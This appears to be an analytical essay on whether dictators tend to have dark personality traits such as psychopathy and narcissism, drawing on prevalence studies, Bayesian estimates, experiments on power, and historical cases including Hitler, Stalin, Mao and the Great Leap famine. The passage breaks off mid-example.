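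Most of the rulers on Svolik's list are obscure. According to *svolik_leader*, Haiti and Bolivia account for 49 of the 708 entries. In 145 entries, a group such as a communist leadership or a military junta had chosen the ruler by consensus, and in 63 the ruler's main background was royal. A prince who inherits a throne may never have had to outmanoeuvre anyone, so we have less reason to expect him to be unusually manipulative or callous. Konstantin Chernenko, an ailing party official who led the Soviet Union for thirteen months, counts as much as Stalin on such a list.

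Counting every ruler equally is the natural way to describe dictators as a group. Weighting each ruler by how many people he ruled and for how long would instead describe the sort of man the typical subject of a dictatorship lived under. Stalin and Mao would then count for far more than dozens of minor generals, and the share with dark traits would probably be higher.

### Atatürk, Lee Kuan Yew and other milder autocrats

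People who doubt that dictators generally have dark traits often point to autocrats with better records. Althaus and Baumann give Atatürk, Lee Kuan Yew and King Juan Carlos of Spain, among others, as examples, and say these men seemed to have more benevolent personalities than Hitler, Stalin and Mao. But they offer no evidence for this and seem to infer the personalities from the policies, which is criterion contamination again.

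Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, who led Turkey from 1923 until his death in 1938, is a weaker counterexample than he first appears. In 1926, after the authorities uncovered a plot to kill him, special tribunals hanged more than a dozen people, including Mehmet Arif, an old friend who had fought beside him. In 1937 and 1938 the army crushed resistance in the Kurdish region of Dersim and killed more than 13,000 people, by the government's own count. In October 1927 Atatürk spent six days delivering a speech about the national struggle and his own part in it, which alone makes it hard to call him modest. The psychoanalyst Vamık Volkan and the historian Norman Itzkowitz argued in *The Immortal Atatürk* (1984) that he was highly narcissistic but used his grandiosity mainly to rebuild his country, though their book has the usual weaknesses of psychobiography.

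Ludwig classes Atatürk, Hitler, Stalin and Mao as "visionaries", rulers who set out to remake their societies. C-SPAN reports that Atatürk came first on Ludwig's scale of political greatness, with 31 points to Mao's 30 and Stalin's 29. The scale measures achievements such as conquest and social change rather than personality, but the scores suggest that Atatürk's ambitions were comparable to theirs. He killed far fewer people in pursuing them.

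Lee Kuan Yew, prime minister of Singapore from 1959 to 1990, seems to have been less vain. He gave up the premiership voluntarily, although he stayed in the cabinet for another two decades, and he asked his family to demolish his house after his death, which would keep it from becoming a monument. But his government and its allies detained more than 100 left-wing opponents in February 1963, and his government later held the opposition politician Chia Thye Poh for 23 years without trial. Lee said he had always thought Machiavelli was right about fear, and added, "If nobody is afraid of me, I'm meaningless." He also held regular elections, though on terms that made defeat very unlikely, so some people would not call him a dictator.

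Atatürk and Lee are therefore good evidence that an autocrat can have dark traits, at least to some degree, without killing millions, but poor evidence that an autocrat can lack such traits altogether. Juan Carlos is a better candidate for an autocrat without them. He inherited most of Franco's powers in November 1975 and had given up nearly all of them by the end of 1978. But he had not fought for those powers, so we can infer little from his case about men who did.

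A few clear counterexamples would refute the claim that all dictators have dark traits, but not the claim that most do. Ludwig's broader survey, *King of the Mountain*, counts somewhat against any single type. He writes that rulers had a wide range of personalities and shared only a fervent desire to rule. His rulers include democratic leaders, though, and he also reports high rates of paranoia among certain kinds of ruler.

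### How common are the traits in the general population?

There are reasonable estimates for psychopathy and narcissistic personality disorder, but they vary widely. The psychopathy figures below come from *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García et al., 2021), a meta-analysis of 16 samples totalling 11,497 people. The figures for narcissistic personality disorder come from two studies that *What is malevolence?* summarises.

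| Trait and how researchers measured it | Share of people | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy, all instruments | 4.5% | 1.6–7.9% |
| Psychopathy, strict checklist (PCL-R) | 1.2% | 0–3.7% |
| Psychopathy, other instruments | 5.4% | 1.9–9.5% |
| Psychopathy, men only | 7.9% | 1.6–15.8% |
| Psychopathy, workers in certain organisations | 12.9% | 3.2–24.7% |
| Narcissistic personality disorder, loose counting rule | 6.2% | not given |
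| Narcissistic personality disorder, strict counting rule | 1.0% | not given |
| Narcissistic personality disorder, meta-analysis | 1.9% | 0.1–5.6% |

The psychopathy rate depends heavily on the test used. The Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R) has 20 items that a trained rater scores from an interview and the person's files, and the usual cut-off is 30 out of 40. Robert Hare developed it with prisoners, and some items cover juvenile delinquency, committing many types of crime and having parole revoked. A callous politician with a clean record would score zero on these items. Stalin, who helped organise robberies and repeatedly escaped from exile, might score quite highly, but partly because he belonged to an illegal party.

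Most of the other studies used self-report questionnaires. These identify callous people who have never been in trouble with the law, so their results are probably more relevant to rulers. But each questionnaire needs its own cut-off score, and lowering it slightly can add many people to the count.

The rate of psychopathy also varied with the kind of people sampled. It was 1.9 percent in community samples, 8.1 percent among university students, and highest, at 12.9 percent, among groups such as managers, procurement staff and advertising workers. The highest figure comes from only three studies with 668 people, and findings about procurement managers may not apply to generals and party secretaries. The rate for men is more clearly relevant, since Ludwig found no woman who ruled as a dictator.

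All the samples came from North America, Europe and Australia. *What is malevolence?* warns that a system such as North Korea's may select so strongly for malevolence that the population rate hardly matters.

Sanz-García and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which 27.8 percent of homicide offenders reached the PCL-R cut-off for psychopathy. That is more than twenty times the rate in the general population, but most people convicted of homicide still fall below the cut-off. So even if every dictator had ordered someone's murder, it would not follow that most of them were psychopaths.

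The estimates for narcissistic personality disorder differ mainly because researchers counted symptoms differently. The 6.2 percent and 1.0 percent come from the same survey of 43,093 American adults. For the higher figure, a person needed five of the nine symptoms, at least one of which had to cause social or occupational problems. For the lower figure, every symptom that counted towards the diagnosis had to cause distress or impairment. The looser rule seems more suitable for dictators, whose symptoms may cause problems mainly for other people.

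There seems to be no usable population rate for sadism. The nearest figure in *What is malevolence?* comes from a survey of more than 37,000 people in over 30 countries, in which nearly 17 percent agreed that they would like to make some people suffer, even if it meant going to hell with them. Agreeing with one statement does not measure a lasting trait, and many of those who agreed may have been thinking of someone who had wronged them, so 17 percent is far too high an estimate of how common sadism is.

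Machiavellianism has no agreed rate either. In the same survey, 14.5 percent of respondents strongly agreed that it is wise to keep track of information they could use against people later, but a cautious employee with a bad boss could agree with that without being manipulative.

### From a base rate to a share of dictators

If people with a trait were no more likely than others to become dictators, the trait would be as common among dictators as in the population. If they were *m* times as likely, Bayes' rule gives:

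odds that a dictator has the trait = *m* × odds that an ordinary person has it

A base rate of 4.5 percent means odds of 0.045 ÷ 0.955, or 0.047. If psychopaths were 10 times as likely as others to become dictators, the odds would rise to 0.47, and 32 percent of dictators would be psychopaths.

| Population rate of psychopathy | Share of dictators if *m* = 10 | Share of dictators if *m* = 50 | *m* needed for half of dictators |
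|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2% (strict checklist) | 11% | 38% | 82 |
| 4.5% (all instruments) | 32% | 70% | 21 |
| 7.9% (men, all instruments) | 46% | 81% | 12 |

Even if psychopaths were 10 times as likely as other people to become dictators, most dictators could still have been non-psychopaths, because non-psychopaths are so much more common.

The same calculation for narcissistic personality disorder, with a base rate of 6.2 percent and *m* = 10, gives 40 percent. If the two conditions were unrelated among dictators, 59 percent of dictators would have at least one of them and 13 percent would have both. If they tended to occur together, as dark traits do in the general population, fewer dictators would have at least one and more would have both. The share of dictators with "dark traits" therefore depends a good deal on whether having one trait is enough to count.

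Nobody knows the real value of *m*. To measure it directly, researchers would need to know what share of dictators had the trait, which is what they are trying to find out. Estimating it from famous dictators would bring back the problem of selection on the outcome.

Research on other occupations gives some idea of *m*. Comparing the 12.9 percent in organisations with the 1.9 percent in community samples gives an *m* of about 7.6, though the confidence interval for the organisations' figure alone means it could be anywhere from about 2 to 17. *Dark Personalities in Power*, a master's thesis (Carson, 2022), cites studies that found psychopathy in 16 to 21 percent of business leaders, against about 1 percent of the population, which would make *m* roughly 19 to 26. But the 1 percent comes from the strict checklist and the business studies used other measures, so the comparison probably exaggerates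 the difference.

There is less evidence about politicians. According to *What is malevolence?*, candidates for German state parliaments scored 0.5 to 0.7 points higher than German students on a five-point measure of the Dark Factor. Becoming a dictator is much rarer and more dangerous than standing for a state parliament, so the multiplier for dictators could be considerably larger.

If psychopathy scores followed a bell curve and the top 4.5 percent of people counted as psychopaths, an *m* of 10 would mean that the average dictator scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the average person. An *m* of 50 would put him about 2.2 standard deviations above, in the top 1 or 2 percent of the population. A gap that large is plausible for men who fought their way to absolute power in a civil war or a purge, but harder to believe of a whole group that also includes hereditary monarchs, caretakers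 and compromise candidates. For dictators in general, an *m* nearer 10 seems the better guess.

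## Did the traits come before power or grow with it?

Hitler was 43 when he became chancellor, and Stalin was 50 when he defeated his last serious rivals in 1929. Most of the evidence about their personalities comes from later years, and there are two ways to explain it. People who already have dark traits may be more likely to reach the top (selection), or ruling may make people vainer, more suspicious or more callous than they were before.

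If the traits came before power, mainly because people who had them were more likely to win it, a future dictator should already have stood out from his rivals, and his personality should have changed little once he won. If power mainly produced the traits, he should have been fairly ordinary beforehand, become worse the longer he ruled, and perhaps improved if he lost office.

A dictator's conduct may worsen after he takes power even if his traits stay the same, because a man who wanted his rivals shot at 30 could not have it done until he controlled the police. To show that Stalin changed, one needs evidence of what he wanted earlier, as well as of what he did.

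### How dark traits could help someone win power

*What is malevolence?* argues that dark traits plausibly increase people's desire for power, their ability to win it and their chances of keeping it. Modest advantages at each stage would multiply into a large one.

Carson cites research in which people high in dark-triad traits had more political ambition than others. They may also be better at winning power. Narcissists tend to emerge as leaders in groups of strangers because they seem confident and are often socially skilled. Psychopathic people have fewer scruples about lying or ruining a colleague's reputation. Carson expects these advantages to be greatest where the rules are vague and the rewards of leadership are large. Once in power, a ruler who feels no loyalty to old allies can remove them before they become a threat.

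Some of these advantages wear off. In 1998 Delroy Paulhus found that students in discussion groups liked narcissistic members at the first meeting but had turned against them by the seventh. A study of salespeople found that Machiavellians sold slightly more than others but got much worse evaluations from their supervisors. A bad reputation among colleagues would hurt a politician they can vote out, until he has the power to have them arrested.

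Revolutions may favour ruthless risk-takers. The political scientist Jeff Colgan argued in 2013 that revolutions tend to bring ambitious, risk-tolerant leaders to power, and found that such leaders were more likely than others to start international conflicts. Most revolts fail and the penalty is often death, so cautious people stay out of them. The winners then compete for control of a state whose old rules no longer apply.

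Revolutionary states may be aggressive partly for reasons other than their leaders' characters. *Revolutionary Pathways* (Colgan and Lucas, 2017) separates the effect of the new leader from that of the revolution itself, which disrupts established relationships and creates uncertainty at home and abroad. Revolutions also often produce personalist dictatorships, in which nobody can restrain the leader. A leader can also tolerate risk without being callous. Few people would call Nelson Mandela a psychopath, though he risked execution for his cause.

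### Evidence from elections

Elections provide the only large body of data on whether dark traits help people win office. Nai (2019), in *The Electoral Success of Angels and Demons*, used expert ratings of 122 candidates in 55 national elections. Candidates rated one point higher in psychopathy, on a scale from 0 to 4, tended to win about 6 percent more of the vote.

That figure is uncertain. When Nai controlled for incumbency, campaign style and other factors, the gain was 4.2 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.6 to 8.9. Comparing only candidates in the same election gave a gain of 7.2 points, but that interval also included zero. Conscientiousness was more clearly associated with success, while narcissism and Machiavellianism were not associated with it across the whole group.

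The experts also rated the candidates after the vote, so they may have seen more boldness in those who had done well. Voters do not seem to like dark traits. Smith and colleagues describe a study of 426 responses in which people who thought Hillary Clinton or Donald Trump more narcissistic were less likely to choose that candidate. But people may also call a candidate narcissistic because they already oppose him or her.

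*Who Are the “Dark” Politicians?* (Maier, Dian and Oschatz, 2022) surveyed 1,632 candidates in six German state elections. They scored 0.5 to 0.7 points higher than students on a five-point scale of dark traits. However, the candidates answered a six-item questionnaire written for politicians, while the students had answered different ones. One item was "I want my rivals to fail", which almost anyone standing for election could agree with, so part of the gap may reflect the candidates' situation. On the other hand, dark traits usually decline with age and the candidates averaged 45, so a comparison with people their own age might have produced a larger gap.

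The candidates who won scored 0.13 points lower on dark traits than those who lost, though this difference almost disappeared once Maier and colleagues controlled for basic personality traits such as honesty and agreeableness. If dark traits matter in German state politics, they seem to affect who stands for office more than who wins. No comparable data exist for dictators, among whom selection for these traits may well be stronger.

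### The pathocracy thesis

The Polish psychologist Andrzej Łobaczewski, who lived under both Nazi and communist rule, thought that selection could eventually fill a whole government with people who have these traits. He called the result a "pathocracy". Taylor (2021) describes the stages in *The problem of pathocracy*. A disordered leader attracts normal people who mistake his impulsiveness for decisiveness and his narcissism for confidence. Others with psychopathic traits see an opportunity and join him. Decent officials resign or lose their posts, until people without empathy or conscience run the government.

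Taylor supports the thesis, but most of his evidence comes from companies. He cites an Australian survey in which 5.6 percent of white-collar workers had a psychopathic supervisor, and an estimate that 12 percent of senior corporate managers have psychopathic traits. Even if these figures are right, most managers lack such traits, and the figures do not show that psychopaths gradually drive everyone else out. Łobaczewski's own research cannot supply the missing evidence, because by his account he lost his data along with earlier drafts of his book and wrote the surviving version from memory.

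The thesis also understates what ordinary people, such as many of Stalin's subordinates, will do out of fear or ambition. A government can commit mass murder with mostly normal staff, so its crimes are poor evidence that psychopaths have taken it over.

### How power might change a ruler

The political scientist Betty Glad argued that the traits come before power and get worse with it. In *Why Tyrants Go Too Far* (2002), which discusses Stalin, Hitler, Saddam Hussein and several ancient rulers, she asks why tyrants who were skilful enough to win power then undermine themselves. In her account, a malignant narcissist has grandiose fantasies from the start, but other people force him to keep them in check while he is weak. Once he has absolute power, nobody dares correct him and, in a passage that Nai quotes, his fantasies "are apt to become his guides to action". He overreaches and fails.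 Because he cannot blame himself, he becomes more paranoid, and even fewer people are willing to tell him the truth.

This fits Hitler's invasion of the Soviet Union and Saddam's invasion of Kuwait quite well, but an ordinary overconfident ruler surrounded by flatterers might make the same mistakes. Glad also started from tyrants who overreached, so her cases cannot show how often malignant narcissists in power do not. A theory of tyrants should also be able to explain Franco, who kept Spain out of the Second World War and died in office at 82.

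David Owen, a doctor and former British foreign secretary, gave power a larger role. In 2009 he and the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson proposed "hubris syndrome", a personality change that develops in people who hold great power. They listed 14 signs, including messianic zeal, identifying oneself with the nation, and contempt for the practical details of policy. In *Speech by the Rt Hon Lord Owen* (2010), he said that the syndrome tends to fade once the person no longer holds power.

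Owen and Davidson based hubris syndrome on American presidents and British prime ministers, so it needs testing on dictators. Hektoen International suggests that Hitler, Stalin and Mao may qualify. But according to The Psychologist, Owen has said the syndrome occurs only in people who were previously normal, and nobody has shown that these three were. The definition also makes the theory hard to test, because if doctors can diagnose the syndrome only when the signs appear after someone gains power, every case will seem to show that power came first. Most of the 14 signs concern overconfidence, which is dangerous in a ruler but differs from cruelty.

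### Experiments on power and corruption

Experiments can separate the two explanations because researchers can assign power at random. In a 2015 study, *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues assigned 162 Swiss business students to be leaders and let them divide real money between themselves and their followers. Every leader could take a selfish option that gave him 5 units for every 6 his followers lost. Some leaders had three followers instead of one. Some had an extra option that was three times as profitable as the ordinary selfish one and three times as damaging.

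| Share of leaders predicted to choose a selfish option | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

In a second experiment, the researchers asked everyone what a responsible leader should do, and only about 3 percent chose the selfish option. They then appointed 168 leaders, who made 15 decisions each, and gave 72 of them extra followers and later the more profitable option. Among leaders who had not endorsed the selfish option beforehand, 19 percent of those given extra power never took it after their power began to grow, compared with 47 percent of the other leaders over the same period. Honest people behaved better at first, but Bendahan and colleagues found no sign that honesty protected them from the effect of power. The effect was stronger in people with high testosterone.

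These effects are large, but some of them may not be due to power. Leaders with the fourth option had more to gain from selfishness. When a leader had three followers, each lost only a third as much as a single follower would have, which may have made the choice feel less cruel. Even if power did lead students to take more money in a laboratory, that is no reason to think it changed their personalities.

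Mead (2018) came closer to measuring personality. Her team told 206 people that they had earned the best leadership score, then told half of them that they would be the boss in a group task. Among participants with high testosterone, becoming the boss raised scores for the entitled and exploitative part of narcissism. Participants filled in the questionnaire soon after hearing the news, so the result does not show that the change would last. Still, decades of absolute authority could plausibly have a much larger effect than being made the boss of a group task.

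Other experiments found that power can make people behave better. Katherine DeCelles and colleagues reported in 2012 that power made people more selfish if being moral mattered little to their self-image, but less selfish if it mattered a great deal. In 2008 Michel Handgraaf and colleagues found that people dividing money gave more to powerless recipients than to those with a little power, apparently because total dependence made them feel responsible. Power may therefore amplify traits people already have.

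### Hitler before 1933

The young Hitler was grandiose, but there is little sign that he was cruel. He left school at 16, and the Academy of Fine Arts in Vienna rejected him in 1907 and 1908. August Kubizek, who shared a room with him in Vienna, remembered long monologues, plans to rebuild the city of Linz, and rages at a world that failed to recognise his talent. Kubizek is not an ideal witness, because he published his memoir in 1953 and had begun writing about Hitler for the Nazi Party. But Kubizek's account fits Hitler's conduct, since Hitler neither learned a trade nor looked for regular work after the rejections.

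From 1910 to 1913 Hitler lived in a men's hostel and painted postcards. The historian Brigitte Hamann found that he got on well with several Jewish residents and sold his pictures through Jewish dealers. He served for four years in the First World War and rose no higher than roughly lance corporal. His regiment's adjutant, Fritz Wiedemann, later said that his superiors thought he lacked the qualities of a leader. So until he was 30 Hitler showed hardly any sign of wanting power over others or of being able to get it, which counts against a strong version of selection.

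Hitler's self-regard seems to have grown once he had an audience. In July 1921 he resigned from the Nazi Party and said he would return only if he was given dictatorial control of it. Ian Kershaw argues that until 1923 Hitler mostly saw himself as a "drummer" preparing the way for a great leader, and that in prison in 1924, surrounded by admirers, he decided that he was that leader. In March 1936, a week after sending troops into the Rhineland, he told a crowd in Munich that he was following the path of Providence with the certainty of a sleepwalker. Much of this growth came before he controlled the state, so devoted followers and repeated success may be enough to make someone more narcissistic.

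Some writers look for the cause of these traits in childhood. Publishers Weekly's review of *Tyrannical Minds*, a book by the psychologist Dean Haycock, reports his view that Hitler, Mao and Saddam all experienced deep loss and early neglect or abuse. Hitler was 10 when a brother died, 13 when his father died and 18 when his mother died. But such losses were common around 1900, and Haycock studied people who became tyrants. To show that these experiences matter, he would also need to know how many bereaved or beaten children grew up to be harmless.

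### Stalin before and after 1929

Some evidence of Stalin's coldness dates from before he had any power. In 1914 he shared lodgings in Siberian exile with another Bolshevik, Yakov Sverdlov, who complained in a letter that Stalin was too much of an individualist in everyday life. The two men soon moved apart. Stalin's later crimes could not have influenced Sverdlov's account, but Sverdlov was complaining only that Stalin was inconsiderate to live with.

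Stalin was having suspected plotters shot on thin evidence as early as 1918, when Lenin sent him to the city of Tsaritsyn to secure grain. Yet Trotsky was equally ruthless that summer. After one regiment abandoned its position, he had its commander, commissar and a number of its soldiers shot. Ruthless men had probably already been more likely to become Bolshevik leaders, and Stalin's conduct at Tsaritsyn does not show that he was the most ruthless of them.

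Carson argues that Stalin's dark traits gave him a decisive advantage in a party with loose rules. The traits probably helped, but so did luck. Sverdlov, who had run the party's organisation, died in 1919, and Lenin suffered his first stroke in May 1922, weeks after Stalin became general secretary.

Stephen Kotkin argues in his biography that building and running the dictatorship made Stalin the man he became. In Kotkin's account, the letter in which Lenin apparently called for Stalin's removal troubled him throughout the 1920s. Rivals kept bringing it up, he repeatedly offered to resign, and he came to see himself as a victim. The job also encouraged suspicion, because the communists had seized power by force, ruled a mostly peasant population that had not chosen them, and expected capitalist countries to attack. After 1929 Stalin forced peasants into collective farms, and when famine followed,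 criticism within the party deepened his sense of betrayal.

The contrast between the 1920s and the 1930s supports Kotkin. In February 1929 Stalin had Trotsky deported, and in the late 1930s he had most of his other former rivals shot. But he may have been unable to kill such prominent people earlier without turning his colleagues against him. In the summer of 1930, less than a year after defeating Bukharin, he wrote privately to Molotov that the economist Nikolai Kondratiev and several others must be shot. Kondratiev went to prison, and the regime executed him in 1938. So Stalin already wanted to kill harmless specialists at the start of his personal rule, which leaves little time for supreme power to have changed him, although he had been one of the most powerful men in the country since 1922.

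Stalin's successors also pose a difficulty for Kotkin. They inherited much the same system and foreign enemies, but after executing the police chief Lavrenty Beria and some of his associates, they let defeated rivals live. However, they had seen the results of Stalin killing his colleagues, so caution may explain their restraint even if they were no kinder than he was.

Soviet accounts of when Stalin changed are also unreliable. In 1956 Khrushchev praised Stalin's earlier fight against opposition groups within the party and dated Stalin's worst abuses of power to the years after 1934. This dating let him condemn the murder of loyal communists without condemning collectivisation, on which the Soviet economy still depended.

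### A mixed account

The evidence fits a combination of selection and change better than it fits either alone. Simon & Schuster's summary of Haycock's book describes one version, in which a person is born with the potential for brutal traits, a harsh childhood develops them, and political instability gives him the chance to take power. Ruling could then strengthen those traits. If Stalin was already one standard deviation more callous than the average Bolshevik leader in 1922, and ruling added another, someone who studied him only in 1937 would mistake the full two standard deviations for his original personality.

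How much a trait grows with power probably depends on the trait. Narcissism seems to grow with applause, as it did in Hitler, and the experiment on new bosses also suggests this. Psychopathy usually appears early, and a diagnosis of antisocial personality disorder requires signs of serious misconduct before the age of 15. A ruler who only in his fifties becomes indifferent to other people's deaths may therefore have got used to killing without being a clinical psychopath.

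A mixed account also predicts that losing power would only partly reverse these traits. A deposed dictator should become less grandiose and perhaps less suspicious, but someone who was callous at 20 should still be callous in exile. Khrushchev and Bokassa might provide evidence because both lived for years after losing power, whereas Hitler, Stalin, Mao and Kim Il-sung all died in office.

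## How much of the harm was due to the ruler's personality?

A trait caused harm only if there would have been less harm if the same man, in the same position, had lacked it. Evidence that a ruler mattered doesn't show that his personality was the reason, because rulers also differ in their beliefs, abilities and the dangers they face. There is good evidence that individual dictators made a large difference, but much less evidence about which of their characteristics was responsible.

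### The case for personality

Occasionally a ruler's view of himself visibly shaped a decision. On 22 August 1939, ten days before he invaded Poland, Hitler told his generals that no one would ever again have the confidence of the German people as he did, and that an assassin might kill him at any time. He also gave economic and diplomatic reasons for war, but his belief that he was irreplaceable was a reason not to wait. Other German leaders had been more cautious during the Czechoslovak crisis of 1938, when Göring worked for a settlement and several generals planned to overthrow Hitler if he started a war.

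Althaus and Baumann note that Khrushchev and Gorbachev were Marxist-Leninists like Stalin but did far less harm. They argue that ideologies leave room for interpretation, and that a malevolent ruler can make one worse, as Stalin and Mao did. They also point out that psychopathy predicts ordinary murder, including planned murder, so it would be odd if it played no part in murder by governments.

The comparison with Khrushchev is not quite fair to Stalin, because Stalin had already forced the peasants into collective farms, so Khrushchev never had to decide whether to do it. The analogy with murder is also loose, since a murderer usually acts alone, while a dictator needs thousands of people to carry out his orders.

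### The case for ideology, institutions, war and error

A ruler with ordinary feelings can do enormous harm if he believes that whole classes or races stand in the way of a better world. War makes this easier. The Nazis had persecuted Jews since 1933, but began killing them systematically only after invading the Soviet Union in 1941. Many of the deaths under Mao resulted from policies he expected to make people richer.

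Institutions can also make cruelty useful to almost any ruler. In 2008 the political scientist James Vreeland reported that torture was slightly more common in dictatorships with several legal parties than in those without, averaging 3.1 against 2.8 on a five-point scale. The rulers' characters don't easily explain this difference. One explanation is that when a regime permits some opposition, more people test the limits and the police punish more of them. But the gap is small, and the data cover only 1985 to 1996, after Hitler, Stalin and Mao had died, so personality could still explain much of the harm.

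Concentrating power in one man may do damage whatever his personality. Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025), in *The Personalist Penalty*, report that economic growth from the 1960s to 2010 averaged 2.4 percent a year in democracies, 2.31 percent in dictatorships with working institutions, and 1.37 percent in personalist dictatorships. Their possible explanations include frightened subordinates hiding bad news and personalist rulers choosing loyal officials over competent ones. However, if dark traits help people become personalist rulers, those traits could account for some of the slower growth.

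### What happens to growth when a ruler dies

Comparing good and bad periods under different rulers cannot show whether the rulers caused them, because bad times also cause rulers to lose power. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying 57 leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents between 1945 and 2000. The timing of such deaths is more or less random with respect to the economy, so if leaders make no difference, growth should change no more around these deaths than at other times.

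Jones and Olken compared average growth in the five years before each death with the five years after, leaving out the year of the death itself. They then asked whether the changes, up or down, were unusually large for those countries. Their measure, *J*, would be about 1 if leaders did not matter, and it came to 1.31. It implies a typical difference between leaders of:

effect of a one-standard-deviation better leader = *s* × √((*J* − 1) ÷ *T*)

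Here *s* is the usual year-to-year variation in growth, about 6 percentage points, and *T* is the five years in each period. The result is about 1.5 percentage points of growth a year, if each leader's quality is unrelated to his predecessor's. Repeating the test on dates five or six years before the deaths showed no unusual changes, which suggests that the deaths caused the changes in growth.

The effect came mainly from autocracies. For the 29 autocrats *J* was 1.62, which implies an effect of 2.1 percentage points a year, while for the 22 democratic leaders it was exactly 1. *National Leadership and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2008) presents this as support for the sociologist Max Weber's view that leaders matter most where other institutions are weak. A democratic leader who wants to abolish private farming has to get past a legislature, courts and voters, whereas an autocrat may only have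 to give the order. Among autocrats, the effect was strong in the nine cases without political parties and undetectable in the 15 with them. Stalin and Mao both headed ruling parties that formally constrained them, but each had made his party obey him.

Berry and Fowler (2021) suggest in *Leadership or luck?* that the difference may also arise because democracies choose leaders of more similar quality. They also warn that a leader's sudden death can disrupt an economy whatever the leader was like. Instead of relying on deaths, they shuffled the order of leaders within each country 1,000 times, and only three shuffles explained growth better than the real order did. They estimate that leaders account for about 24 percent of the variation in growth within countries, and they too found little effect in democracies.

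Identifying which leaders mattered is much harder. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, could distinguish the contribution to economic growth of only about 45 of 650 leaders from zero, and autocrats were not overrepresented among the 45. Assuming that every leader contributed nothing gave smaller errors than estimating each leader's contribution from growth during his time in office.

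None of this research measures personality, so a "better" leader might be kinder, cleverer or less attached to central planning. Growth also rose after some autocrats' deaths and fell after others, with an average change of only 0.4 points. Growth rates also don't measure killing. Jones and Olken found no unusual change in wars after leaders died, though wars are rare enough that they could have missed a change.

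Other research does link leaders to political violence. *Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken, 2009) compared successful and failed assassination attempts. It found that killing an autocrat made a move towards democracy 13 percentage points more likely in the following year, and that assassinations also affected the intensity of small conflicts. *Why Leaders Fight* (Horowitz, Stam and Ellis, 2015) argues that who holds office affects when countries go to war, but it emphasises experiences such as military service rather than dark traits.

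### After Stalin's death

Stalin died on 5 March 1953, and within a month his successors had reversed some of his most important policies. They cancelled about twenty large construction projects, many of which relied on prison labour. On 27 March they announced an amnesty that freed about 1.2 million of the 2.5 million people in the camps and labour colonies. On 4 April they cleared the doctors accused of murdering Soviet leaders and admitted that investigators had used illegal methods to get confessions. The same day, Beria, the police chief, banned the beating of prisoners. The new leaders also decided in March to seek an end to the Korean War, and the two sides signed an armistice in July.

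The party still had its monopoly of power after Stalin's death, and collective farms, censorship and the political police all survived. The amnesty excluded most political prisoners. Soviet forces used tanks to put down an uprising in East Germany in June 1953, a revolt in the Kengir labour camp in 1954 and a revolution in Hungary in 1956.

The number of people sent to the camps for political crimes fell sharply after Stalin died in 1953, but the decline had begun before his death. Convictions for political crimes dropped from about 55,000 in 1951 to about 29,000 in 1952. In 1957, after a new crackdown, courts convicted about 2,000 people of anti-Soviet agitation.

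The men who made these changes had served Stalin for years and had signed many of his death sentences. They had the same ideology, party and foreign enemies in April as in February. This is strong evidence that Stalin himself had been keeping the Doctors' Plot and much of the camp system going.

Stalin's death does not show which of his traits was responsible for the harm, because it removed his suspicion, callousness, beliefs, unique authority and illness all at once. Alexander Myasnikov, one of the doctors at his deathbed, thought that hardened arteries in Stalin's brain might have made him more suspicious. If so, some of his conduct in his last years reflected disease rather than a lasting trait.

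Beria's part in the reforms makes it hard to credit them to kinder rulers. He had run the secret police during years of torture and mass deportation, yet he proposed the amnesty. He may simply have seen that the camps were wasteful and that he needed popularity, and one of Stalin's last purges had targeted people close to Beria. A callous man can therefore reduce cruelty when it suits him. Khrushchev, who later released most of the political prisoners, scored highest for psychopathy in Haviland's study. Either that score is misleading or a fairly psychopathic ruler dismantled much of the terror.

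### After Mao's death

Mao died on 9 September 1976. On 6 October his successor, Hua Guofeng, arrested the Gang of Four, a radical group made up of Mao's widow, Jiang Qing, and three of her allies. The arrests ended the group's influence over the press and culture, but most other changes took longer. Competitive university entrance examinations returned in late 1977, and in January 1979 the party removed the hereditary labels that had marked most former landlords and their families as class enemies.

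Mao's successor, Hua Guofeng, at first promised to uphold whatever Mao had decided. The people's communes lasted into the early 1980s, and the party still punished dissent severely. In December 1977 officials in Jiangxi executed Li Jiulian, a young woman who had criticised the Cultural Revolution. The worst killing of the Cultural Revolution had ended by about 1971, so Mao's death in 1976 cannot explain why it stopped. In 1989 the army killed hundreds of protesters in Beijing, and possibly many more, under leaders whom Mao had purged.

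According to Jones and Olken, China's economy grew by an average of 1.7 percent a year under Mao and 5.9 percent afterwards. But the second figure depends heavily on Deng Xiaoping, who won control in 1978 and allowed markets to spread. Had the Gang of Four won instead, growth might have stayed low and Mao would have seemed to matter less. The comparison is also weak evidence about the effects of callousness, since a gentle ruler who believed in communes could have kept China poor.

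### The Great Leap famine

China's famine of 1959 to 1961 probably killed more people than any other event under the four rulers except the Second World War. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) gives a range of 16.5 to 45 million deaths. Dikötter, in *Mao's Great Leap to Famine*, estimates at least 45 million and says that officials tortured to death or executed 2 to 3 million of them. On his figures, roughly 4 to 7 percent of the victims died by direct violence and nearly all the rest from hunger, exhaustion and disease.

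Chinese official histories blame the Great Leap Forward famine on party mistakes, natural disasters and the withdrawal of Soviet aid, according to ChinaFile's *The Worst Man-Made Catastrophe, Ever*. But the Soviet specialists left only in the summer of 1960, when millions had already died. The Chinese-language article *誤判與堅持* ("Misjudgement and Persistence") lists at least eleven scholarly explanations for the famine, including the failure of communal canteens and peasants' loss of the right to leave the communes.

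The disaster began with ideology and haste. In 1958 Mao and his colleagues expected collective labour to increase output dramatically, so they merged farms into huge communes and sent millions of peasants to make steel. After the campaign against "Rightists", local officials were afraid to report disappointing results. The Association for Asian Studies' *China's Great Leap Forward* describes how impossible targets led to widespread fraud and intimidation. The government announced a 1958 grain harvest of 375 million tonnes, but the true figure was about 200 million.

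Officials then took grain according to what they expected a region to produce, and took a larger share from more productive regions. Meng and colleagues found that on average the countryside still had enough food to avoid a severe famine, but the food was badly distributed, and death rates were higher in regions that produced more food per person. To see how this could happen, suppose the state leaves each peasant 250 kilograms of the expected harvest and takes the rest, and every harvest then falls 25 percent short.

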